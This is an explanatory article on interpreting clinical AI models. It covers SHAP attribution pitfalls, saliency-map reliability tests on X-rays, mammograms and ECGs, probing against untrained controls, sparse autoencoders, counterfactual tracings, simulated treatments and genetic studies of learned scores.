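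Suppose the baseline risk is 0.10. For one patient, the model gives a risk of 0.30 from input A alone, 0.28 from input B alone and 0.32 from both. If A is added first, it raises the risk by 0.20 and B then raises it by 0.02. If B is added first, it raises the risk by 0.18 and A then raises it by 0.04. Averaging the two orders gives A an attribution of (0.20 + 0.04)/2 = 0.12 and B an attribution of (0.18 + 0.02)/2 = 0.10, which add up to the whole rise of 0.22.

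A doctor who sees these two numbers might assume that the risk would have been 0.20 without A. It would have been 0.28, because either input alone gives nearly the whole prediction. Very different models can produce the same pair of Shapley values:

| How the inputs relate | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Fall in risk if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
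| They overlap | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| They add up | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| They work mainly in combination | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

This is a problem for any claim that one modality "drives" a biomarker. If A is an ECG and B is a blood test, a paper could call the ECG the main driver in all three cases, since it has the larger share. But a clinic that omitted the ECG would lose little of the signal if the inputs overlap, and all of it if they work in combination. To support the claim, researchers would have to report the output with each data type alone and with each one removed. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates these quantities for predictive performance. Marginal importance is the gain from using a variable on its own, conditional importance is the gain from adding it after all the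 others, and Shapley importance averages the gain over every possible subset.

An input can also receive credit without improving the prediction. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one quantity affects a second, the second affects a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. Once the third is known, the other two do not improve the prediction. If every step adds the same amount of random variation, Shapley's rule still assigns only 61% of the explained variance to the third quantity, 28% to the second and 11% to the first. The shares would be the same if the chain ran backwards, with the outcome being a disease that changes the third quantity, which changes the second, which changes the first. This is because linear relationships with normally distributed noise can produce the same data in either direction. Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish a cause of a disease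 from its consequences.

Some clinical papers acknowledge this limit. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* presents a model that predicts calcium deposits in the coronary arteries. The model's top five inputs by SHAP are age, sex, high blood pressure, pulse and fatty liver disease, but the paper notes that this ranking does not establish independent biological or causal effects.

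### Filling in the missing inputs

Shapley's formula needs the model's output when some inputs are missing, but most trained models cannot run with blanks. SHAP software fills each blank with values from other people, runs the model many times and averages the results. With marginal sampling, those people are chosen at random, while with conditional sampling they are people who resemble the patient on the available inputs.

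If a patient has a systolic pressure (the peak of each beat) of 85 mmHg and the software has to fill in the mean pressure, marginal sampling may supply 95 mmHg, which is impossible because the mean cannot exceed the peak. Conditional sampling would supply something like 60 to 65 mmHg. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, default to marginal sampling. When inputs depend on one another, this default tests the model on unrealistic patients and can make correlated variables look more important than they are.

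The choice between marginal and conditional sampling can determine whether an input that the model does not use receives credit. Suppose a model's output is the mean pressure, measured in standard deviations above average, and the model does not use systolic pressure. The two pressures have a correlation of 0.9, and a patient is two standard deviations above average on both. Marginal sampling gives mean pressure a credit of 2 and systolic pressure a credit of 0. Under conditional sampling, knowing only the patient's systolic pressure raises the expected mean pressure to 1.8. Systolic pressure then gets a credit of (1.8 + 0)/2 = 0.9, which is 45% of the total, and mean pressure gets (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1.

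Both results are correct, but they measure different things. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that marginal sampling always gives zero to an input the model does not use, whereas conditional sampling reflects the information an input carries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, which physiological signals rarely are. Marginal sampling suits a developer checking whether a model relies on a hospital's scanner marks, while conditional sampling suits a researcher studying what a signal reveals about the score. Neither method predicts what would happen to the patient if a drug lowered their systolic pressure.

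When inputs overlap, which one the model relies on can also be arbitrary. Laboratories calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, from blood creatinine. Two training runs may produce models that make nearly identical predictions, even though one relies on creatinine and the other on the filtration rate. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP can split credit arbitrarily between such pairs, and gives systolic and mean arterial pressure as another example. A change in the top-ranked input between two versions of a biomarker may therefore have no physiological meaning.

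### Credit for whole data types

To compare how much an ECG and a blood panel contribute to a prediction, researchers can add up the SHAP values of each one's features or compute a single Shapley value for each data type. MM-SHAP, a common version of the first approach, adds up absolute values. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) argues that this discards the direction of each contribution and any interaction between data types. For instance, if half of the ECG features raise a patient's predicted risk by 0.10 in total and the other half lower it by 0.10, the ECG has no net effect, but its absolute total is 0.20.

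*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) proposes a decomposition for two data types that reports their joint effect separately. Each main effect is the change in the score when one data type is restored on its own, and the joint effect is the remainder. For the overlapping inputs in the table above, the main effects are 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B, and the joint effect is −0.16. For the inputs that work mainly in combination, the corresponding values are 0.02, 0 and +0.20. A negative joint effect indicates overlap, so this decomposition distinguishes the two cases, which plain Shapley values do not.

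When a patient has not had every test, feature attributions can still give credit to the missing ones. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied 307 people with mild cognitive impairment from a long-running Alzheimer's research project. A model used six data types to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov hid every combination of the four expensive ones (MRI scans, amyloid scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype) and measured the share of Shapley credit that went to the hidden tests. Across five ways of handling missing data, this share averaged between 12% and 23%, and it was between 28% and 45% when all four tests were hidden. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. It occurs because most of these methods give the model a stand-in value, which affects the output like any other input. A doctor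 could therefore read that an amyloid scan contributed to the predicted risk of a patient who never had one.

The size of the problem depends on the reference against which credit is measured. One of the five methods replaces a missing test with the average from the training patients. For this method, Kamalov found a phantom share of 17.8% when the reference was a sample of real participants, but exactly zero when it was an all-average patient. The zero was an artefact, because the replacement value and the reference value were identical and swapping them could not change the model's output. Adding a flag that marks a test as missing gave the lowest share overall, about 12%.

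### Gradients and heat maps

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every possible group of inputs, which is impractical for an ECG with tens of thousands of readings. Developers of signal and image models often use the gradient instead, which is how fast the score changes when one reading or pixel changes slightly. A plain gradient can mislead when the score is close to its maximum, because a small change to any reading then has almost no effect, even if that reading helped raise the score.

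Integrated gradients is a method that avoids this by following the score all the way from a reference recording x′ to the patient's recording x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the score and α moves from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the patient). The integral is the average gradient of the score with respect to reading i along this path, and the method multiplies it by the reading's distance from the reference. The credits then add up to the difference between the patient's score and the reference's score. *CardioLoom* (2026), which presents a general-purpose ECG model, uses a flat line of zeros as the reference, approximates the integral at 128 points, and checks this sum. With this reference, a reading of zero volts gets no credit, and readings near zero tend to get little. This is a drawback for ECGs because some diagnoses depend on nearly flat segments.

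The coloured heat maps shown with medical images usually come from Grad-CAM. The last layers of an image network reduce the picture to a coarse grid of cells, with many channels that each respond to a learned pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, adds up the channels in every cell and keeps the positive values. In the chest X-ray network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the grid was ten cells by ten, so the map could not locate a small nodule precisely. Chapagai and colleagues also note that in this type of network, the map before negative values are removed adds up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. It shows where the evidence for the score lies in the image, but cannot serve as an independent check on whether the score is right.

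### Tests of reliability

A heat map can look sensible without depending on anything the network has learned. An edge detector, for example, would trace the outline of the heart in every chest X-ray. To test for this, researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and check whether the map changes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes this test, which uses rank correlation to measure how similar the old and new maps are. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier findings that some attribution methods produce nearly the same map after randomisation, and so cannot be explaining the trained model.

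Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They had trained both on X-rays from the NIH. Randomising only the final layer reduced the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. Both passed, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

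The same study compared Grad-CAM with SHAP and with LIME, a method that hides random patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. For each map, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly the credit was concentrated on the chest. In the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME agreed only weakly with both (0.06 to 0.45). In the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed (0.51 to 0.62), while Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with both (0.08 to 0.22). A hospital that compared two methods could therefore find that they agree or disagree depending on the type of network.

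The disagreement is larger for heart tracings (ECGs). In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on a public ECG dataset, one for each of four heart conditions. They applied 13 gradient-based methods to the networks and measured how much of the credit fell within the part of the heartbeat that guidelines tell cardiologists to examine. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, this is the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch after the QRS spike. A popular method called LRP-ε, which passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, put 4.6% of its credit there, compared with 38.1% if credit were assigned at random. A variant of LRP-ε that uses the sign of each voltage but not its size put 63.8% there. Both methods were applied to the same network and recordings, so the difference came entirely from the attribution method.

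Signal height seems to explain the methods' uneven performance. Methods that multiply by the voltage, or subtract a reference from it, tend to assign credit to the tallest parts of the tracing. For integrated gradients, the average correlation between credit and voltage was 0.69. These methods looked excellent for the two bundle branch blocks, where the diagnostic region is the tall QRS complex, and LRP-ε put 97% of its credit in that region for one of them. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition. So when a gradient-based map for the weak-pumping score highlights the QRS complex, a cardiologist cannot tell from the map alone whether the model relies on that complex or the method simply favours tall waves.

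Gumpfer and colleagues tested whether the maps were plausible by comparing them with guidelines, but did not test whether they were faithful to what the networks used. If a network had learned to detect ischaemia from some other part of the heartbeat, the variant with 63.8% of its credit in the ST segment would be the less faithful one. The overall pattern still counts against the voltage-driven methods, because they highlighted similar parts of the heartbeat whichever condition the network had learned to detect.

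*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested both properties on 1,345 mammogram views with a confirmed cancer. Dense breast tissue appears white, as many tumours do, and can hide them. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense breasts. Adjusting for differences between the two groups removed about half of that gap, mainly because dense breasts more often contained clusters of calcium specks, which are harder to locate than solid lumps.

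A map that misses the cancer may be wrong about the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something else. To find out which, Jaheen removed the most highlighted pixels from each view and compared the fall in the score with the fall after removing the least highlighted ones. Jaheen replaced the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that using a fixed value instead can distort the test. The most highlighted pixels mattered more in 94% to 99% of views, so the maps did mark pixels that the networks used. Jaheen then removed the cancer itself. Compared with removing patches of the same shape elsewhere, this lowered the score less in dense breasts than in others. Part of the gap therefore arose because the networks relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense.

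Radiologists locate findings in X-rays much more reliably than Grad-CAM maps do. For 57.5% of 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford, the map for Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network peaked inside the area that radiologists had outlined. The figure for their transformer was 38.1%. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, they hit the area in 88.8% of cases.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a strange-looking map could alert a doctor to a wrong result, using 303,768 decisions per network at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The maps of false positives were usually as well centred on the chest as those of true positives. Adding a measure of this centring to an error detector based on the network's own confidence raised its AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any site. Among the convolutional network's positive results in Hanoi, 56.6% were false. Keeping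 only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it only to 50.3%. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) similarly found that, for a model that estimates the pulse from video, the share of credit that fell on the person's skin was unrelated to the error in the estimated heart rate.

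### When SHAP results are called physiologically meaningful

Studies of wearable devices often make claims about the body directly from a SHAP ranking. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) used three public datasets from a research wristband that records movement, heart rate, skin temperature and electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's conductance caused by sweating). The models distinguished stress from two kinds of exercise, high from low exam marks, and mental effort from rest. Shahriar concluded that SHAP had uncovered "physiologically meaningful feature contributions".

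In the exercise data, the movement features ranked highest. Shahriar suggests that they reflect tiny movements linked to arousal, posture and engagement. A simpler reading is that people on an exercise bike move differently from people doing mental arithmetic. Shahriar's own removal tests fit this reading. The full model had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.908, and movement alone achieved 0.805. Removing movement lowered the F1 to 0.738, but removing heart rate lowered it only to 0.899. The model mostly detected activity, so it reveals little about the nervous system's response to stress.

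The models also transferred poorly to new people. In the main test, the best accuracies for the exercise, exam and mental-effort data were 0.962, 0.977 and 0.985. When Shahriar trained on everyone except one person and tested on that person, the averages were 0.715, 0.632 and 0.499, the last no better than chance. The paper describes the main test as separating participants too, but so large a drop suggests that the models had learned the habits of individuals. This would be easy with the exam data, which cover only ten students, each with a single label throughout. A model that recognises how a particular student fidgets could assign the right label without detecting anything about exam performance. SHAP would then correctly identify the inputs the model used, but a physiological explanation based on them would be wrong.

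This evidence answers only one of the three questions about a score, namely which inputs move it. Shahriar did not measure anything outside the model, such as stress hormones in saliva, that could show which bodily state the score tracks, and did not test the causal chain. Rizzo et al. (2025) similarly distinguish explaining a model from explaining the world its data describe. Sweating is well known to rise under stress, so a SHAP plot that agrees with this is plausible but adds no evidence about the body.

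Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*, did more to back up their attributions. They analysed the pulse waves of 176 intensive-care patients and 154 emergency patients in the hours before staff recognised a stroke. The most important feature was crest time, the time each pulse takes to reach its peak. The importance rankings in the two groups correlated at 0.865. On the same data, pulse shape also predicted better than heart rate alone, with an F1 higher by 0.123. Compared with heart rate and heart rate variability together, the advantage shrank to 0.049, with a confidence interval that included zero.

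These checks help identify which property of the pulse matters, but the link to stroke is less certain. Every "warning" recording came later in a patient's stay than the "stable" recordings, so anything that drifts over hours of monitoring, such as the depth of sedation, could separate them in both groups. The labels were also unbalanced. In the comparison with heart rate, 13,238 of the 15,117 recordings were warnings, so a rule that called every recording a warning would have had an F1 of about 0.93, close to the study's main result of 0.94 for the same hospital. In high-risk patients who had no stroke, the model flagged 29% of recordings in one group and 14% in the other, which suggests that drift is not the whole explanation. A model that had learned to detect drift could produce the same matching importance rankings, so the rankings are not evidence against drift.

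## How can researchers find out which bodily processes a model has picked up?

Feature attribution shows only which inputs influenced a model's score. To find out which state of the body the score tracks, researchers have to examine what the model computes between input and output, or compare the score with facts about the patient that the model never received. They have five main methods for doing this, and each can produce a convincing but wrong answer for a different reason.

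### Probing the internal representation

The main part of an ECG network, the encoder, condenses the tracing into a list of several hundred numbers, called the internal representation, and a small final step computes the score from that list. Probing tests which bodily quantities can be predicted from the list. Researchers need a trained encoder and a group of patients who have both a recording and a separate measurement of some bodily quantity, such as ejection fraction from an ultrasound scan or potassium from a blood test. For arterial stiffness, *HiPPT* (2026) used the speed at which the pulse wave travels from the neck to the groin in 560 people, and counted 10 metres per second or more as stiff. Researchers leave the encoder unchanged, fit a simple linear model (the probe) that predicts the measurement from the list, and test its accuracy for each quantity on other patients.

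High probe accuracy doesn't prove that the encoder learned about the quantity in training, because the probe is also trained. For example, if tracings differed only in the height H and width W of the QRS complex, an untrained encoder, whose weights are still random, might output 0.4H + 0.9W and 0.7H − 0.2W. A probe could recover W almost exactly by multiplying the first output by 0.99 and subtracting 0.56 times the second. This works because the random weights preserve the width information already in the tracing.

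A probing study needs to fit the same kind of probe to an untrained encoder as a control. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran this control alongside five published ECG encoders trained on 800,035 tracings.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, untrained encoder | AUROC, five trained encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction of 45% or less | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Filling pressure of the left heart, measured by catheter | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
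| Pressure in the lung artery, measured by catheter | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Ejection fraction below 40% within a year | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.83 |

For low ejection fraction, only one trained encoder did better than the untrained one, by 0.02. Someone who reported only the 0.88 could have claimed that the network had learned how the heart pumps. Berger and colleagues suspect that the relevant signal is so obvious in the tracing that random processing leaves it intact. They also tried 36 other untrained encoders. On the structural heart disease dataset, the convolutional ones averaged 0.77 and the transformers 0.73, so a fair control should share the design of the model under study.

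Training improves probe results much more for some quantities than for others. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) presents an encoder trained to match ECGs with five kinds of clinical report. Probes of this encoder had a higher AUROC than probes of an untrained encoder for reduced ejection fraction (0.907 versus 0.849) and for sinus arrhythmia, an uneven spacing of otherwise normal beats (0.944 versus 0.582). For complete left bundle branch block, the AUROC was 0.998 with the trained encoder and 0.996 with the untrained one, so the nearly perfect result is almost no evidence about what the encoder learned.

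Models of the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, have done even worse against controls. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested five published models and one of their own. For half of the models, an untrained copy matched or beat the trained encoder on sleep staging and emotion recognition. On emotion recognition and imagined movement, no model beat a baseline that used only the signal's power in five frequency bands. They also found that choosing which layer of a network to probe by looking at the test results inflated the best score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. The benefit of training varies by dataset. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.793 for a trained encoder against 0.691 for untrained copies on one dataset, but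 the untrained copies did better on another.

Even a probe that clearly beats its control can mislead, because the model's score may not use the quantity that the probe recovers from the representation. An encoder will usually preserve traces of the patient's age, heart rate and recording device, and the final step may give some of these no weight. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a classifier used the choice of EEG reference. An EEG measures voltages relative to a reference, and researchers can recalculate the same recording with a different one. They trained one classifier on data in which the choice of reference was correlated with the diagnosis, and a control classifier on data in which it was not. Then they reversed the pairing on the same test recordings. The first classifier's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22, and the control was unaffected.

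Removing two directions from the representation fixed the problem without measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. This worked less reliably on real ECG data, where the type of recording device correlates with the kind of patient. For one model, removing the device signal eliminated 91% of the extra vulnerability. For another, the device signal also contained information about the disease, and removing it would have lowered AUROC by 0.039. How easily a probe could detect the recording conditions also did not predict how well a model would transfer to new data, since the relationship was negative on one dataset and positive on another. To show that a score depends on a bodily quantity, researchers likewise have to change the part of the representation that encodes the quantity and observe the score.

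### Concept tests and sparse autoencoders

A concept test makes such a change mathematically. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018. To test whether a score responds to a broad QRS complex, a researcher runs tracings with and without one through the network and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their internal representations. The direction in which the classifier's output rises is the concept activation vector, v. For each patient, the researcher then computes

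∇f(h) · v

which is how fast the score f changes as the patient's representation h moves slightly in that direction. If the score rises for nearly all patients, and does not do so for directions computed from randomly chosen groups of tracings, it is sensitive to the concept.

This method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and labelled. The direction may also capture other differences between the two groups. Patients with a broad QRS are older on average, so the direction may partly represent age.

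A sparse autoencoder doesn't require labelled concepts. It addresses the problem that networks represent more properties than they have internal numbers, so that each number takes part in representing several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each internal representation x as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

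The term b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, and each z is how active the corresponding feature is. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while forcing most of the z values to be zero. Researchers then look up the recordings in which a feature is most active and try to name the feature.

Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained an autoencoder on the internal representations of CSFM, an ECG model that represents each tenth of a second of each lead with 768 numbers. They used about nine million of these representations from 150,000 ECGs. The autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which about 128 are active at a time. One feature is active during premature beats from the lower chambers and inactive during the normal beats around them. Another is active during the long pauses between beats in people with a slow heart rhythm. For 16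 diagnoses, the best single feature had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the 768 original numbers. This gap probably overstates the improvement, because there were more features than original numbers to choose from.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether predictions depend on the features. They fitted a separate linear predictor for each of four targets, including left bundle branch block and death within a year, and identified the feature that contributed most to each prediction. Setting that feature to zero in 80 ECGs lowered the predictor's output, measured before conversion to a probability, by 0.62 for bundle branch block and 0.27 for death. Removing a random feature of similar size and frequency changed nothing. Removing a feature for atrial fibrillation also changed nothing, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers had picked a feature at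 right angles to the linear predictor, which cannot respond to such a change.

Naming thousands of features by hand is impractical, so Duan and colleagues had a language model describe them and then predict, from each description alone, where the feature would be active. In a random sample of 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65. They drew the sample from the 2,991 features they counted as interpretable, about 37% of the total, so a large share of the autoencoder's features still have no name.

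Sparse autoencoders are characteristically unstable, in that two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce different lists of features. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained 450 autoencoders on six ECG models and matched up the features from repeated runs. In tracings from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, the average similarity of matched features was only 0.29 to 0.38, where identical features would score close to 1. CSFM, the model that *CADENCE* analysed, had the lowest value. Its features together spanned much the same space in each run, with an overlap of 0.78, but the runs divided that space into different features. Because a named feature is partly a product of one training run, researchers should check that it reappears in others before relying on it.

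Across the six models, the average correlation between an ECG measurement and its best feature was also only 0.03 to 0.09 higher with learned features than with randomly generated ones. Duan notes that the benchmark does not establish physiological mechanisms. The features describe patterns in the tracing, and a feature for a broad QRS is just as active whether an old scar or an electrical fault caused the delay.

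### Counterfactual tracings and images

A heat map can show that the T wave, the part of the tracing that follows the QRS complex, matters to a score. *Signal or noise?* points out that the relevant feature could be the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval that it ends. A counterfactual identifies which one by showing what the patient's tracing would look like if the score were higher.

Researchers need the trained score and a generative model, which has learned to turn a list of numbers into a realistic tracing. They convert the patient's tracing into such a list, z, and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the score:

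z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

G(z) is the tracing that the generator produces from z, f is the score, the gradient is taken with respect to z, and η is a small step size. A cardiologist compares the tracings from before and after the change. *MiMICRI* applies the idea to heart scans. Its criteria for a good counterfactual include changing as little as possible and remaining plausible. Researchers could then check, for example, whether thinning the heart's muscular wall in a scan lowers the predicted chance of high blood pressure, as a doctor would expect.

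The method is easiest to trust when the right answer is known. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) uses eight models, six of which predict simple properties of the tracing itself, such as the height of the R wave or the time between beats. If the score is R-wave height, the altered tracing should have taller R waves and little other change. The other two models predict atrial fibrillation and blood potassium. Doctors also know what to look for with high potassium, which makes the heart muscle recover faster after each beat and so makes the T wave tall and narrow. *CoFE* (2025) also tested models for atrial fibrillation and potassium, and reports that the altered features matched established clinical knowledge.

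Some altered tracings are harder to interpret. *ExECG* (2026) describes one that raised the model's probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The alterations included signs of the disease, but they also made the height of the peaks more variable in a way that atrial fibrillation does not directly explain. The classifier may respond to this variability, or the generator may have added it because it tends to occur with atrial fibrillation in the generator's training data. Researchers cannot tell which from the tracing alone.

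This method's typical failure is to change features the score ignores along with those it uses, which matters most for scores with no known right answer. Suppose a score for weak pumping depends only on the width of the QRS complex, and patients with a wide QRS usually also have deep S waves. A generator trained on those patients will tend to deepen the S waves as it widens the complex, and a cardiologist may conclude that the score measures the thickness of the heart muscle. Researchers can check for this by altering one property at a time and recomputing the score. If deepening the S waves alone leaves the score unchanged, the score does not depend on them.

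Clinicians' ratings cannot replace this check because they measure plausibility. A generator that adds textbook signs of a disease would be rated highly even if the classifier relied on something else. In *UniCoMTE* (2025), experts rated how well altered ECGs explained a classification. The average rating was above 3.5 for every condition except sinus bradycardia, a normal but slow rhythm, perhaps because it changes the spacing of the beats and not their shape.

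### Querying a model of several organ systems

Probes, sparse features and counterfactuals are usually applied to one kind of signal. A generative model trained on many kinds of measurement from the same people can relate a signal from one organ to the state of another. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, HealthFormer, trained on data from more than 15,000 participants in a long-running study, the Human Phenotype Project. The 667 measurements include blood tests, body composition, sleep, continuous glucose readings, gut bacteria, diet and medication.

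HealthFormer works much like a language model. Its developers convert each person's history into a time-ordered sequence of symbols, one for each measurement or event, and train the model to predict what comes next. A user specifies a measurement and a future date, and the model returns a probability for each possible value. To simulate a drug, the user adds the drug's symbol to the sequence and compares the new prediction with the original. In one illustration, a person with an LDL cholesterol of 160 mg/dL has a predicted value of 175 without a statin and 110 with one.

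The same procedure can reveal links between organ systems. Lutsker and colleagues gave the model a single measurement, such as the frequency of breathing disturbances during sleep, and had it predict another, such as waist circumference. For this pair, the correlation between the predicted relationship and the one observed in the population was 0.91. They also derived a biological age from the model's internal representation and compared it with measurements in a US health survey. After adjustment for actual age and sex, people with a higher biological age were more likely to have disease and had worse metabolic measurements. These associations link the learned score to physiology but do not show which process raises it.

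Lutsker and colleagues checked the simulated treatments against two kinds of evidence. One was 41 results from published randomised trials of drugs, exercise and combinations of treatments. For each trial, they generated artificial patients with the same average characteristics as the real ones, added the treatment and compared the predicted change with the published one. The predicted change was in the right direction in all 41 cases, and its size fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30. The table gives some of the predictions that fell inside the interval and some that fell outside it, as percentage changes from the starting value.

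| Treatment and outcome | Predicted change | Change in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, fall in LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| Amlodipine, fall in systolic pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Atorvastatin, fall in LDL cholesterol | 25.1% | 37% |
| Rosuvastatin, fall in LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
| High-dose semaglutide, fall in weight | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Ramipril, fall in systolic pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
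| Empagliflozin, fall in systolic pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% |

The perfect record on direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the treatments compared all work and a rule that always predicts improvement would probably have done as well. The predicted effect sizes are a better test, but counting how many fall inside a confidence interval makes a prediction more likely to pass when the trial is imprecise. The prediction for empagliflozin with losartan was 4.2 percentage points too high but counted as a hit because the interval was wide, from 7.2% to 15.1%. For losartan alone, a prediction 2.4 points too low counted as a miss because the interval was narrow.

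The pattern of HealthFormer's errors shows what it learned. It underestimated the effects of the strongest treatments. Lutsker and colleagues explain that few participants in the training data had such large changes and that the symbols for statins do not record the dose. It overestimated several side benefits, such as the effect of the diabetes drug empagliflozin on blood pressure. People who start a diabetes drug often change their diet or other medicines at the same time, so a model trained on observational data may attribute the whole improvement to the drug. HealthFormer typically fails in this way because its simulated interventions predict what happens to the kind of person who receives a treatment, which can differ from the effect of the treatment itself.

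The other check used a nutrition trial with 200 participants who were not in the training data. The model predicted each person's change over six months, and its predictions had a correlation with the actual changes of 0.61 for fasting glucose and 0.78 for diastolic blood pressure. Across the six best-measured outcomes, the average correlation was 0.39 when the model had only the starting measurements, and 0.64 when it also had the glucose readings, diet logs and interim clinic results collected during the six months. Some of this success may be regression to the mean, because a person whose first reading was unusually high will usually have a lower one later, whatever they eat. Lutsker and colleagues compared the model with a prediction of no change, and that comparison cannot rule this out. They describe the model's outputs as associations, not causal effects, and present the simulations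 as hypotheses for future trials.

### Genetic studies of a learned score

The methods described so far all depend on measurements of the patient's current state, which disease and treatment can alter. Inherited DNA is fixed at conception, so if people who inherit a particular variant have higher scores on average, neither the score nor the disease can have caused the variant.

In a genome-wide association study, researchers compute the score for tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose DNA they have sampled. For each of several million common variants, they fit

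score = a + b × (copies of the variant) + effects of age, sex and ancestry

where a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies. Since they run so many tests, they accept a link only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by one million. The output is a list of regions of the genome, and researchers compare the genes in these regions with what is already known about them.

Genetic links to the weak-pumping score could help distinguish the two chains of events that produce the same broad QRS on the tracing. Variants near SCN5A, the gene for the main sodium channel in heart muscle, affect how fast the electrical impulse spreads. Variants near BAG3, which helps muscle cells dispose of damaged proteins, affect the strength of the muscle. The score would seem to track conduction if it is linked mainly to genes like SCN5A, and the muscle itself if it is linked to genes like BAG3.

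Cosentino, Behsaz and colleagues showed in 2023 that a genetic study can link an opaque score to biology. They trained a network to estimate the risk of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, from raw spirograms, the curves from a test in which a person blows out as hard as possible. A genetic study of the network's score confirmed regions of the genome that earlier research had linked to COPD or lung function, and found 67 new ones. The confirmed regions are good evidence that the score reflects lung biology, since the network had no access to anyone's DNA.

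Researchers often wrongly assume that a gene affects the score by the most obvious route. Certain variants in the genes for nicotine receptors make people smoke more heavily, and smoking damages the lungs. These variants may therefore be linked to a lung score, although the receptors' role in addiction does not explain how airways narrow. One gene can also have several effects. Some SCN5A variants both slow conduction and weaken the heart muscle, so a link to this gene would not show which of these the weak-pumping score detects. Researchers also need to adjust for ancestry. If people of different ancestry attend different hospitals, a score that detects the hospital's scanner will otherwise be linked to any variant that is more common in one of the groups.

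### Why several lines of evidence count for more than one

Agreement between methods is most valuable when the methods have different sources of error. Suppose a researcher thinks the weak-pumping score is equally likely to track delayed electrical activation or heart disease in general. A finding that is three times as likely under the first explanation changes the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Three such findings raise the odds to 27:1, or about 96%, but only if the findings are independent given either explanation. A probe, a sparse autoencoder and a counterfactual generator that all use tracings from one hospital will share that hospital's peculiarities, so their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one result.

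*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* combined two methods. A generative model altered heartbeats from 56 patients, and people who did not know the details of the cases read linked MRI scans. An artefact of the generator could not appear in an MRI scan, so agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than a second set of altered heartbeats. However, the researchers ran both steps on the data they had used to develop the model, and they present the results as hypothesis-generating.

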